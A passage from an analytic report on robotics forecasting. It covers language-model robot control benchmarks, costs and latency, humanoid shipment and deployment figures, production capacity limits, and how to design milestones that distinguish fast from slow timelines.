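| Remembering what it saw | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Following unfamiliar instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |

Astra did best when the hard part was working out what to do. It arranged number tiles to form the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no specialised policy managed more than 4.7%. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best specialised policy. In one failure, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. In a task based on mahjong, it could identify the right tile but never completed the task, while G0.5 completed it in 90% of attempts.

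Astra's first place depends on which tasks RoboDojo includes, as Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out. Without the tasks that test unfamiliar instructions, DM0.5 would lead with an average of 23.7%, compared with Astra's 20.4%. Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, but the specialised policies did not.

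Astra scored 12.7 out of 100 on precision tasks when given partial credit for each completed stage, about three times its success rate. This gap is consistent with its near misses with the puzzle piece.

Showing Astra how to do a task helped less than early videos suggested. A researcher at Carnegie Mellon University recorded a person doing a new task and gave Astra the video, and the robot copied the task on its first try. But when Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one example of each task and compared 340 matched attempts, its overall success rate did not rise. Their examples showed a robot rather than a person, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the larger test is better evidence.

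### One model, several harnesses

Astra's results also vary a lot with the harness. On RoboLab's 120 simulated tabletop tasks, Nvidia's researchers measured a success rate of 66.3% when Astra controlled the robot directly and 74.8% when it worked in a continuous session of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The best specialised policy on the leaderboard scored 51.0%, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) measured 57.1% on the same tasks with a standard budget and 69.2% with ten times as much. Astra's four success rates span almost 18 percentage points, and all are higher than the best specialised policy's, but RoboLab has few tasks that need careful control of force, which suits Astra.

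Robocurve later measured how much the harness affected Astra's ability to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original harness, Astra succeeded in 5 out of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, so the robot didn't have to wait for a new reply before every movement. With these changes, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts and took a median of 4 minutes, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. If the two harnesses were equally good, a difference in success this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. In November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97% on the six easiest RoboDojo tasks with one harness and 66% with another.

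Giving the model more direct control can help even when the task is mostly mental. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%) at tasks that required it to remember what had happened earlier, such as how many times an event had occurred. The reported success rate was 79.1% for a system that used Astra only as a planner and 60.8% for the best learned policy on the leaderboard. People had scored 90.5%, but they used a different interface, so we can't conclude that Astra is better than a person.

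This is good news, but it also makes scores harder for forecasters to interpret. A rise from 66% one year to 97% the next would look like a generation of progress in AI, but a better harness could produce the same gain with no change to the model.

### No laundry in the washing machine

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published a test of nine language models on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The models wrote and ran code to move the robot, and a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model got five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks. It could save instructions for itself before being tested in rooms with a different layout and lighting.

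GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71.0 points out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. The original GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1. These scores include partial credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for steering through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and GPT-6.2 Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. If it completed all 40 attempts at those four tasks, it completed only 21 of the 60 attempts at the other six.

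No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together put five dishes in the rack. Laurente-Ticong reports that the models persistently had trouble grasping objects, and that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

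These failures may be due as much to the robot as to the language models. No specialised policy in RoboColosseum loaded a washing machine with a real G1 either, even after training on 100 demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues found that general models rivalled the specialised ones on robot arms, where grasping is easier.

### What each success costs

Astra is still too slow and expensive for most work. The table gives the costs that testers reported.

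| Test | Success rate | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, direct control | 66.3% | $1.96 per success | 18.6 seconds per model call |
| RoboLab, Codex session | 74.8% | $36.40 per success | – |
| Toropov's harder sorting test | 90% | About $5 per attempt | – |
| Robocurve's bottles, original harness | 50% | $164.34 per attempt | 16.6 minutes |
| Robocurve's bottles, modified harness | 100% | $12.72 per attempt | 4 minutes |

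Specialised policies, by contrast, take only milliseconds to choose a movement, as unwire.hk notes. The Codex session was also poor value on RoboLab, where it raised Astra's success rate by 8.5 percentage points at an extra cost of about $300 per additional success.

Even with Robocurve's better harness, the model's processing cost about $190 per hour of work, roughly six times what Tau charges for an hour of cleaning. Lower prices will help, but perhaps not quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists input and output prices 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, and it would take eight or nine such cuts to bring $190 down to $30. Changing the harness reduced the cost of each attempt by 92%, so better software around the model could save more money than cheaper processing.

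Delay matters more for some tasks than for others. An arm can wait 18 seconds before it reaches for a block, but a slipping glass will hit the floor before the next command arrives. Delay is an even bigger problem for walking. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot's team, 2026) describes using Astra to control a simulated robot for 30 seconds of movement. This took 250 model calls averaging about 40 seconds each, or almost three hours. The simulation had to pause during every call, because a robot that kept moving under real conditions would have fallen over.

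Berman and colleagues estimate that real-time control of a robot's legs needs about 83 commands a second. The language models they tested could give one only every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without reasoning first. Even the 2.5-second delay would have to halve nearly eight times to close this gap. That would take about two and a half years if the delay halved every four months, or nearly eight years if it halved every year.

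A language model doesn't need to control every movement, so robots may not have to wait that long. Speed was also a problem for Google's first VLA in 2023, when its largest version could give only one to three commands a second. Figure's Helix avoids this delay by leaving fast movements to a separate network. Galbot's team tried a similar split, with Astra correcting targets and preparing grasps for π0.5. The combination succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks and used 45% fewer tokens than Astra alone, but it again requires a policy trained on robot data.

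### Is general AI carrying over?

The best evidence for rapid transfer is how suddenly language models improved. Astra's success rate on RoboDojo was about 25 times that of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, which succeeded 0.88% of the time with the same harness. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 25 points more than GPT-6 Astra in the humanoid test. If such gains continue, progress will be much faster than a forecast based only on the past progress of specialised policies would predict.

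OpenAI has acted as if it expects general language models to control robots. In November it dissolved its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. At the start of the year, the researchers had thought that video models such as Sora were the best route to capable robots. The company told Fortune that its general models had since proved directly applicable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026). OpenAI was also trying to cut costs, so the reorganisation is weak evidence about what its models can do. The company doesn't appear to have published a robotics benchmark. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly hopes to show a humanoid in public in 2027 (Ryan, *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*).

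The reason Astra improved so much also matters. Williams notes that it was unusually good at making 3D models on a computer. If its skill with robots came from the same general spatial ability, further progress in AI should make models better at controlling robots. But outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data, and OpenAI had a robotics team at the time. If the company trained Astra on robot tasks, its results are weaker evidence of what general progress alone will achieve. One large improvement also doesn't establish a trend, and Berman and colleagues had found in July that direct control of robots improved much less consistently from model to model than high-level supervision did.

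The case for caution is based on Astra's failures at tasks that involve contact, such as those with puzzle pieces, towers and tubes. A lack of touch can't fully explain these failures, though they seem to support Brooks's argument that robots can't learn dexterity without it. The best specialised policy inserted tubes into a rack in 59.3% of RoboDojo attempts and Astra in none, even though specialised policies also generally rely on cameras rather than touch. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell whether Astra lacks physical knowledge, sees too poorly or has the wrong harness. Frequent small corrections probably matter too, and a model that takes many seconds to reply can't make them.

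So far, knowledge from general AI has carried over well to choosing an object and deciding where it should go, but poorly to controlling the last few millimetres of movement. More has carried over than most people expected at the start of 2026, but not enough for the fast schedule, because housework and factory work often require that precise control.

Language models could speed up robotics without controlling a robot. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes an experiment in which coding agents ran eight pairs of robot arms. The agents wrote their own tests of success, tried different training methods and shared the ones that worked. They trained policies that succeeded up to 99% of the time on tasks such as cutting a cable tie, and took about 40 minutes to learn to insert a pin. The agent that usually did best used GPT-5.5, which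 could hardly control a robot directly. But each policy learned only one task, and a home robot would need to do thousands. Two of the three agents also failed at a block-pushing task on real robots after all three had solved it in simulation.

A good test of direct control would be to fit unfamiliar plugs, keys and puzzle pieces at human speed. Testers could buy 50 such objects after a model's release, allow no practice, and time a person on each. They should also run the original GPT-6 Astra with the same arms and harness, so that a better harness would raise both scores. If a new general model succeeded with 40 or more of the objects in 2027 and took no more than a few times as long as a person, the pace of progress in language models would be a reasonable guide to the pace in robots. If new models kept failing with most of the objects while mastering blocks and bowls, tasks that depend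 on contact would probably need their own training data, and the forecasts of Brooks and Hurst would look more plausible. A language model working with a small, fast policy should also count, provided nobody has trained that policy on the same objects.

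## From working robots to widespread ones

A robot that could fit most unfamiliar plugs and keys at human speed would become widespread only if customers found it worth buying and its maker had the factories to build more. The fast schedule doesn't depend on sales, but people often cite sales as evidence that robots can already do useful work.

### Who buys humanoids

Companies shipped about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, according to a Bank of America estimate cited in a Reuters investigation (Khaleej Times, *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*, 2026). Shipments have since grown quickly. The research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026) and more than 16,000 from July to September (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026).

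Other counts differ a lot. Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, put the first half at 19,100, but a Chinese industry committee counted over 40,000 from China alone, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Such gaps may arise partly because companies disagree about what a humanoid is. Unitree, for example, objects when its rival Agibot counts robots on wheels. Growth rates are therefore meaningful only if both figures come from the same research firm.

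El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year. The last column applies those shares to 22,000 robots.

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Guiding visitors in public places | 19% | 4,200 |
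| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

Factories and warehouses received about 3,900 robots, fewer than one in five of the total. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi said in December that the use of robots in manufacturing and logistics was still at the proof-of-concept stage, so many of these were probably on trial. Most of the growth between July and September came from theme parks, shops and reception desks.

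According to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), Smart Analytics Global found that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. This seems to conflict with Counterpoint's figures, but Counterpoint's categories other than data and research also add up to 70%. The two firms may be describing the same market if a robot that dances in a shopping centre counts as commercial.

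A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) estimates that only about 10% of the humanoids built in 2025 went into real-world applications, mostly in small pilots that depended on subsidies, investors or business partners. In The Straits Times' *China robot makers flock to Beijing show, seek path to mass adoption*, robotics consultant Georg Stieler estimates that 50% to 70% of those built in 2026 could end up in data factories. That is far above Counterpoint's 27% for data and research, perhaps because his estimate includes robots that manufacturers keep.

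Reuters visited a data factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, where people wearing headsets guide humanoids through jobs such as sorting crates and packaging noodles. A novice trainer might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced one 50. UBTech won an $18 million government tender to equip the centre, but three staff members said it had no clear path to profit. Sales like this one count as demand for robots, but the centre uses the robots to collect training data because they can't yet do these jobs on their own.

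### What robots do at work

Outside China, the best-known humanoid deployment was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure's robots loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. In November 2025, Figure reported more than 1,250 hours of operation and over 90,000 parts loaded, an average of about one part every 50 seconds. Figure aimed for no human interventions during a shift, but does not appear to have published the actual number.

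Agility's Digit robots carry plastic crates in a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Agility announced in November 2025 that the robots had moved 100,000 crates, but that total doesn't show how often someone had to help.

Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch are non-humanoid robots that each do a narrow range of work. Stretch unloads boxes from lorries. Vulcan uses touch sensors to put goods into crowded fabric bins and take them out, which makes it relevant to Brooks's argument about touch. When Amazon introduced Vulcan in 2025, it said the robot could handle about three-quarters of the types of item it stocks and would refer items it couldn't move to a person. Neither robot appears to have a public record of interventions per hour.

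Chinese companies have made more claims about humanoids at work. According to The Indian Express' *China robot makers seek to turn humanoid hype into useful work*, a sales representative for Robotera said it had more than 100 parcel-sorting robots in 15 warehouses, or about seven per warehouse. The Straits Times reports the company's claim that they run continuously for 900 to 1,000 hours, or around 40 days, and are 85% as effective as a human worker. This would be one of the best results in the field if nobody had to help the robots in that time, but the claim doesn't cover whether anyone did.

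Another company, DexForce, says its robots have packed phones at a Lens Technology factory since early 2026 and can detect and straighten a phone lying at an angle. According to Counterpoint, Galbot's project using robots to fetch medicines in pharmacies has moved from a trial to daily operation.

The electronics company Xiaomi has been more candid about its robots' limits. Its president, Lu Weibing, called the humanoids he tested in its car factory "interns". Two of them did 90% of a job in three hours but needed human help with the rest, according to Realtid's *Trots bakåtvolter och kung fu*.

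The startup Futuring Robot says it has tried its robot in more than 500 households for a total of over 50,000 hours (Global Times, *Accounting for 97% of global shipments, China-made humanoid robots start to enter*, 2026). Testing in that many homes exposes the robot to many unfamiliar kitchens, but an average of about 100 hours in each doesn't show that it will last. X Square Robot's longest home deployment has been one month, and the company plans to start selling the service gradually in 2027. Neither company's figures separate the hours a robot worked alone from the hours when a person was controlling it or standing by.

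### Shipments, orders and share prices

Shipments are poor evidence of capability because many buyers want a robot for reasons other than the work it can do. A theme park may buy one for visitors to look at, and a laboratory may buy one to study a task that robots can't yet do. Some buyers have political reasons. In China, state-owned companies placed many of the orders in 2025, which totaled more than 2 billion yuan (about $295 million), according to Morgan Stanley figures in Fortune (2026).

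Orders are even weaker evidence, since a customer can place one before the robot works. Morgan Stanley's analysts note that "development spending can drive hardware orders before widespread commercial adoption," according to Mint's *Chinas humanoid robot investment set to accelerate*. Manufacturers' planned output can also far exceed their sales. Chan (2026), in *China can build humanoids at scale*, describes Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai startup that had received about 1,000 orders and built a few hundred robots but said it could deliver 5,000 by the end of the year.

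Share prices are a poor guide too, because they can change much more than the robots' abilities do. After its first day of trading, Unitree was worth more than 340 billion yuan. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 1.817 billion yuan, so the company was valued at about 140 times its annual revenue at that rate. Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026) reports that the share price then fell by more than half from its peak, even though third-quarter revenue was 70% higher than a year earlier.

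Sales are still some evidence. UBTech says Huawei and Foxconn began buying robots for their production lines in 2026. Both companies know what factory labour costs, but their first purchases may only be experiments.

### Repeat orders and unaided hours

A second, larger order is much better evidence than a first one, because by then the customer has seen the robot work and paid for its breakdowns. Xin Cheng, a partner at the consultancy Bain, watches for repeat orders for this reason. In August 2026 he said most orders were still for one or two robots. Repeat orders can also mislead if a subsidy covers the price or the buyer owns the manufacturer.

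To judge whether a deployed robot saves labour, we need to know how many hours it works for pay and how much human help it gets during those hours, as well as its published work rate. Suppose robots sort parcels at 85% of a worker's rate, as Robotera claims, but need people to watch over them. Ten robots with one person watching them would free up a net 7.5 workers (10 × 0.85 − 1). Two robots with one person watching them would free up only 0.7 of a worker, and robots that each needed their own helper would take more labour than they saved.

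People may also help robots remotely. Hindustan Times reports that some companies employ people in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery vehicles, and remote control alone might make some robots profitable. Interact Analysis expects humanoids' first real commercial use to be teleoperation, in dangerous jobs and in places where local labour is expensive. The record should therefore count both remote and on-site help, as Brooks does for Waymo's taxis.

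The third useful record is how many hours workers spend on the task before and after the robots arrive. If a warehouse reports that its staff spend 80% fewer hours sorting parcels, and they don't spend the saved hours freeing stuck robots, the robots have taken over most of the task. Job losses are a cruder measure, because the company might move its staff to other work or be growing fast enough to still need them.

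DYNA's commercial towel folding comes closer to this standard than most humanoid deployments do, even without a record of how often staff had to help. Humanoid companies could publish all three records without revealing how their robots' control policies work. Few have, which is mild evidence that the figures aren't yet impressive, though companies also keep quiet to protect their customers.

### If everyone wanted one

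Denain and Rivière assume that a robot can already do most manual work and ask how quickly companies could build such robots if demand suddenly became enormous and money were no obstacle. They also assume that people still run the factories, so they leave out the extra speed that might come from robots building robots.

Denain and Rivière estimate that companies built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months since 2022. If that continued, companies would build about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. They have more confidence in the trend for robot dogs, which people already use for inspection and security. Companies built 81,000 robot dogs in 2025, and production was doubling every ten months.

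The table uses several historical cases to show how much a surge in demand can speed up production. For each case, it gives the factor by which output grew each year, before and after demand jumped.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
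| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times, which leaves out the highest and lowest cases. They suppose that demand takes off at the end of 2027, when companies are building 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling production every nine months. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, and the speed-up raises it to between 3.5 and 5.5 times. After three years, production would be about 9 million to 34 million a year, which they round to 10 million to 30 million.

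Their starting point looks reasonable so far. Counterpoint's figure for July to September 2026 is equivalent to 64,000 a year, which would have to double about every ten months to reach 200,000 by the end of 2027.

The comparison with wartime production is harder to trust. Governments at war could order car factories to make tanks, but they are unlikely to do the same for household robots. However, the market for a machine that can replace a worker could be much larger than the market for artillery shells, so there would be more money to remove each bottleneck.

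### Factories and gearboxes

Denain and Rivière also work out what a company would physically need. A new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, but can take as little as six to nine. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant takes roughly six to 10 months.

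One estimate of the floor space needed to build humanoids starts with Agility's RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. It assumes the factory could build 6,000, or about 0.09 per square foot, which is close to the figure for car plants. At that density, building 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

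RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. At its current output per square foot, building the 10 million humanoids would take 12 to 40 times as much space. Output may be low just because RoboFab lacks orders, but nobody has yet shown that a humanoid factory can match a car factory's output per square foot.

Most parts are plentiful. Production is limited most by precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers, and manufacturers make about 3 million of those a year for all purposes. Even if robot companies bought every one, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year. Cycloidal reducers set the same limit, at four per robot and 2 million a year. There are enough servo motors for about 4.5 million humanoids a year.

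That humanoid doesn't have very dexterous hands. Tesla's Optimus has around 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied this design, a robot might need three times as many reducers or more. Finger reducers are also much smaller, so today's suppliers may not have production lines for them. Denain and Rivière reply that early jobs in warehouses won't need such hands and that simple grippers have done precise work. This is fair for warehouses, but a robot that does most manual tasks may need better hands, so their estimates could be too high for the robots in the fast schedule. A wheeled robot with two arms wouldn't need the reducers that a humanoid has in its hips, knees and ankles.

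They expect reducer production to quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could grow 10 to 30 times if demand took off. Their final estimates allow for both factories and parts, and give the yearly rate of production at the end of 2030:

| Robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible with fast expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Robot dogs | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
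| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The lower range for humanoids is cautious. If production kept doubling every nine months from 200,000, with no surge in demand, it would reach 3.2 million by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière's lower range therefore implies that the supply of parts and factories could hold growth to roughly its previous rate, even if demand surged.

Most market forecasts for 2030 are lower still. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million shipments and Bank of America 1.2 million, while Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 for China, not counting robots for internal use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). These firms evidently don't expect parts shortages to limit sales before demand does.

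The estimates also treat the world as one market. In July 2026, the US government banned imports of new Chinese humanoids. By most counts, Chinese companies make at least 95% of the world's humanoids. If a capable robot appeared in 2028, American customers would depend mainly on factories outside China, which usually take at least two years to build.

### A billion robots and 30,000 a year

Musk's prediction of at least a billion robots within ten years needs growth at a wartime pace for a whole decade. Suppose companies build 50,000 humanoids in 2026, and production then grows by the same factor, g, every year from 2027 to 2036. To reach a billion in total:

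50,000 × (g + g² + … + g¹⁰) = 1,000,000,000

The solution is g ≈ 2.56, which means growth of 156% a year, or doubling roughly every nine months. If we start from 100,000, the number a Chinese ministry official expects China to build in 2026, the growth rate falls only to about 138% a year.

This path is conceivable until 2030. Companies would build about 2.2 million humanoids that year and end it at a rate of around 3.4 million a year, which lies between Denain and Rivière's two ranges. But in 2036 they would have to build about 610 million, roughly 18 times the number of wheeled robots, mostly vacuums, built in 2025. At the study's density, that would take about 1,200 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Even if production reached 10 million in 2030, it would still have to grow by about 90% a year for six years.

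American fighter production grew slightly faster than Musk's path requires, but only during the war, and it collapsed when the war ended. Musk's best reply is that robots would build the factories and more robots, but they can't speed up construction until many of them are good at it.

Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, has a much smaller plan to build capacity for 30,000 Atlas humanoids a year by 2028, Parkiet reports. Its present pilot line can make up to 1,000 a year. Boston Dynamics hopes to cut assembly time from a day to about an hour in 2027. Actuators make up around 70% of the cost of Atlas's materials, so another Hyundai company will produce them at cost.

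Hyundai's plan to go from 1,000 to 30,000 in two years means growing about 5.5-fold a year. That is faster than Musk's path, but only for one company starting from almost nothing. It would take 50 such plans to reach the bottom of Denain and Rivière's range for 2030, so Hyundai's plan is well within what they think companies could build, and it is compatible with either schedule.

The plant may produce far less than its capacity, though. RoboFab makes 1.5% to 5% of its target, and if Hyundai's plant did no better, it would make 450 to 1,500 robots a year. Hyundai has one advantage over Agility, because Hyundai Motor and Kia have committed to using about 50,000 of the robots in their own plants, enough to keep the line busy for 20 months at full capacity. That commitment is weak evidence of outside demand, since the buyers belong to the same group as the seller. Amanda McMaster, who runs Boston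 Dynamics' finances, also says it is harder to make the robots pay for themselves than to build them.

### Evidence from customers and suppliers

A year of records from several large customers with no stake in the manufacturer and no subsidy could settle the dispute about paid work. Each customer would publish the robots' paid hours, all the help the robots received, and the staff hours spent on the task before and after. If the robots replaced most of that labour and the customers then bought hundreds more at full price, that would be strong evidence that capability was turning into paid work. If most customers still bought only one or two robots and let the trials lapse, improvements on laboratory tests would not be reaching the workplace. Interact Analysis expects something close to this second outcome for years, and puts the turning point for large-scale commercial use after 2032.

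We can't fully test the production estimates until there is a robot that most employers want. But we can already check whether reducer production is on course to double by 2028, as Denain and Rivière expect, and whether Hyundai's factory produces close to 30,000 robots. Year-long waits and rising prices would show that a lack of factories and parts is limiting the spread of robots. In August 2026, Reuters found falling prices and more capacity than commercial demand, so for now the constraint is a lack of robots that customers find useful.

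## Milestones that would separate the two schedules

Most news about robots will fit both schedules. To find the results that matter, we need to compare how likely each one would be under the fast schedule and under the slow one.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is the first of those probabilities divided by the second. For illustration, suppose someone thinks the two schedules are equally likely and ignores the years between them. Suppose also that companies have a 60% chance of meeting some milestone under the fast schedule and a 10% chance under the slow one, a likelihood ratio of 6. Out of 100 fast futures and 100 slow ones, they would meet the milestone in 60 of the fast futures and 10 of the slow ones. Meeting it would therefore raise the chance that the fast schedule is right from 50% to 86% (60 out of 70), and missing it would lower that chance to 31% (40 out of 130).

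If a milestone has a 90% chance of being met under the fast schedule and a 70% chance under the slow one, meeting it raises belief in the fast schedule only from 50% to 56% (90 out of 160). Missing it would lower that belief to 25%, but the overall chance of a miss is only one in five.

The likelihood ratio doesn't measure how likely the event is to happen. Suppose robots have a 2% chance of doing most of the housework in a million homes by the end of 2027 under the fast schedule, and a 0.1% chance under the slow one. The ratio is 20, but the event almost certainly won't happen, and its absence would lower belief in the fast schedule only from 50% to 49.5%.

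*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores questions by their value of information, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty on average. The unit is the bit, and someone who thinks two outcomes are equally likely has one bit of uncertainty. The first milestone above is worth about 0.21 bits, the second about 0.05, and the million-homes milestone less than 0.01.

Popular forecasting questions tend not to be very informative. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about the risk of human extinction from AI, and asked each for events that were at least 10% likely and would change their minds about that risk. Eight forecasters then rated the resulting questions. Those with answers due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.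 The sample was small and the subject wasn't robots, but the likely reason applies to robotics too. People choose questions because the events interest them, even though those events may reveal little about anything else.

### Races, magazine covers and sales totals

A humanoid called Tiangong Ultra finished a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025 in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Faster times are likely under either schedule. If a new record has a 95% chance under the fast schedule and a 90% chance under the slow one, setting it raises the probability of the fast schedule from 50% to only 51%. A new dance would be similarly weak evidence.

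The half-marathon appears as background in a Manifold market, *Milestone events in humanoid robot development before 2030*. Traders there can bet on a humanoid appearing on the cover of Time magazine (50%) or a walking, talking one going on sale at Amazon (45%). The Time cover depends on what editors find interesting, and a toy might satisfy the Amazon milestone.

Sales totals are only slightly stronger evidence. Metaculus forecasts that 3.47 million domestic humanoids will be sold before 2031, and sales could reach that total even if the machines were remotely operated. Sales could also fall short under the fast schedule if the first capable robot appeared in 2030 and factories had no time to build many. If the chance of reaching the total were, say, 30% under the fast schedule and 20% under the slow one, reaching it would raise a 50% belief in the fast schedule to 60%, and falling short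 would lower it to 47%.

### What a good test needs

The tasks should stay secret until the day of the test, because companies can train on published tasks, as Physical Intelligence did for the Humanoid Olympics. Outsiders should also choose the test sites, since even reorganising a laboratory can cause a robot's control policy to fail.

Nobody should operate the robot remotely. A judge could enforce this by recording all the robot's network traffic and having an observer wherever the company's staff could send commands to the robot. Cutting the internet connection wouldn't work, because many robots depend on a model in a data centre.

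The organisers should fix the number of trials beforehand so that a company can't stop after a lucky streak. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time has about a one in nine chance of getting its first ten attempts right. The organisers should also time a person doing the same tasks in the same rooms, and publish uncut recordings of every attempt.

The test needs a named judge with no stake in the result. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as evaluators for RoboArena but often didn't complete the evaluations they were assigned. The judge would also settle disputed cases, such as when a robot pours out the ice and then knocks over the cup.

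Finally, the result has to come early enough to help us judge between the two schedules. The Metaculus (2024) question about a nappy-changing robot has a median date of July 2041, by which time both schedules will have been proved right or wrong.

Companies may be reluctant to enter even a well-designed test. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, an essay in the newsletter It Can Think, argues that a fair comparison of Figure's, Tesla's and 1X's humanoids would have to resemble a human competition, with the robots racing to load a dishwasher in a test kitchen. Testing the software alone isn't enough, because a robot's joints, motors and sensors often affect its performance more. But the essay says large companies have too much to lose and too little to gain by competing. Testers can buy robots that are on sale and test them without the companies' participation, but they can't do this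 with prototypes.

### The coffee test

The best-known proposal comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In its usual wording, a robot must enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and what it needs, and make coffee. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) dates the proposal to 2007, when Wozniak predicted that robots would "never" be able to make a cup of coffee. In a more encouraging version reported by Assembly Magazine, he challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could walk into his Silicon Valley house and brew a perfect cup.

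The unfamiliar house is a strength of the test, because the robot has to work in a place nobody has prepared. But the task has been public for almost 20 years, so a company could train a robot to make coffee in many other kitchens. The test also has no time limit, set number of trials or judge. It doesn't specify the kind of coffee either, and pressing a button on a pod machine is much easier than using a grinder and a paper filter.

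Robots have already done similar things. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Teaching a Robot to Fetch a Cup of Coffee Matters* describes an experiment from about 2013 in which a research robot called PR2 fetched coffee, finding and operating a lift without human control. More recently, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines*, researchers there built a robot that can prepare coffee in a busy kitchen. News reports could easily describe either robot as having passed the test, even though PR2 only fetched the coffee and the Edinburgh robot's kitchen may not have been unfamiliar to it.

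Manifold has hosted more than one version of *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's "The Coffee Test"*. In November 2025, traders gave a 56% chance of success before 2029. The version with a 2030 deadline stood at 80% in April 2025. These prices are rough guesses because the markets had only 18 and 14 traders. The test also has no judge or procedure, so nobody can officially pass it. Someone parodied this with *Will a human be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's*, noting that no human "has been demonstrated to pass The Coffee Test". Traders in that market put the chance of a human passing before 2040 at 76%.

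A judge could fix the test by choosing 20 houses, asking for one cup in each, and requiring 18 drinkable cups within three times the time a person needs. That would be a respectable test of whether a robot's skill transfers to new places, but it would still cover only one chore, which many people who believe the slow schedule could expect a robot to master. If the chance of success were 85% under the fast schedule and 50% under the slow one, a success would raise a 50% belief in the fast schedule only to 63%.

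Wang Xingxing's threshold, that a robot complete 80% of requests in 80% of unfamiliar settings, is better because it covers many tasks. Its main weakness is that it doesn't specify how many trials to run or who would judge them.

### Seven milestones

The thresholds below are this reference's own proposals. Unless the table says otherwise, the conditions above apply to every test of a robot's abilities.

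| Deadline | Threshold | Who could measure it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
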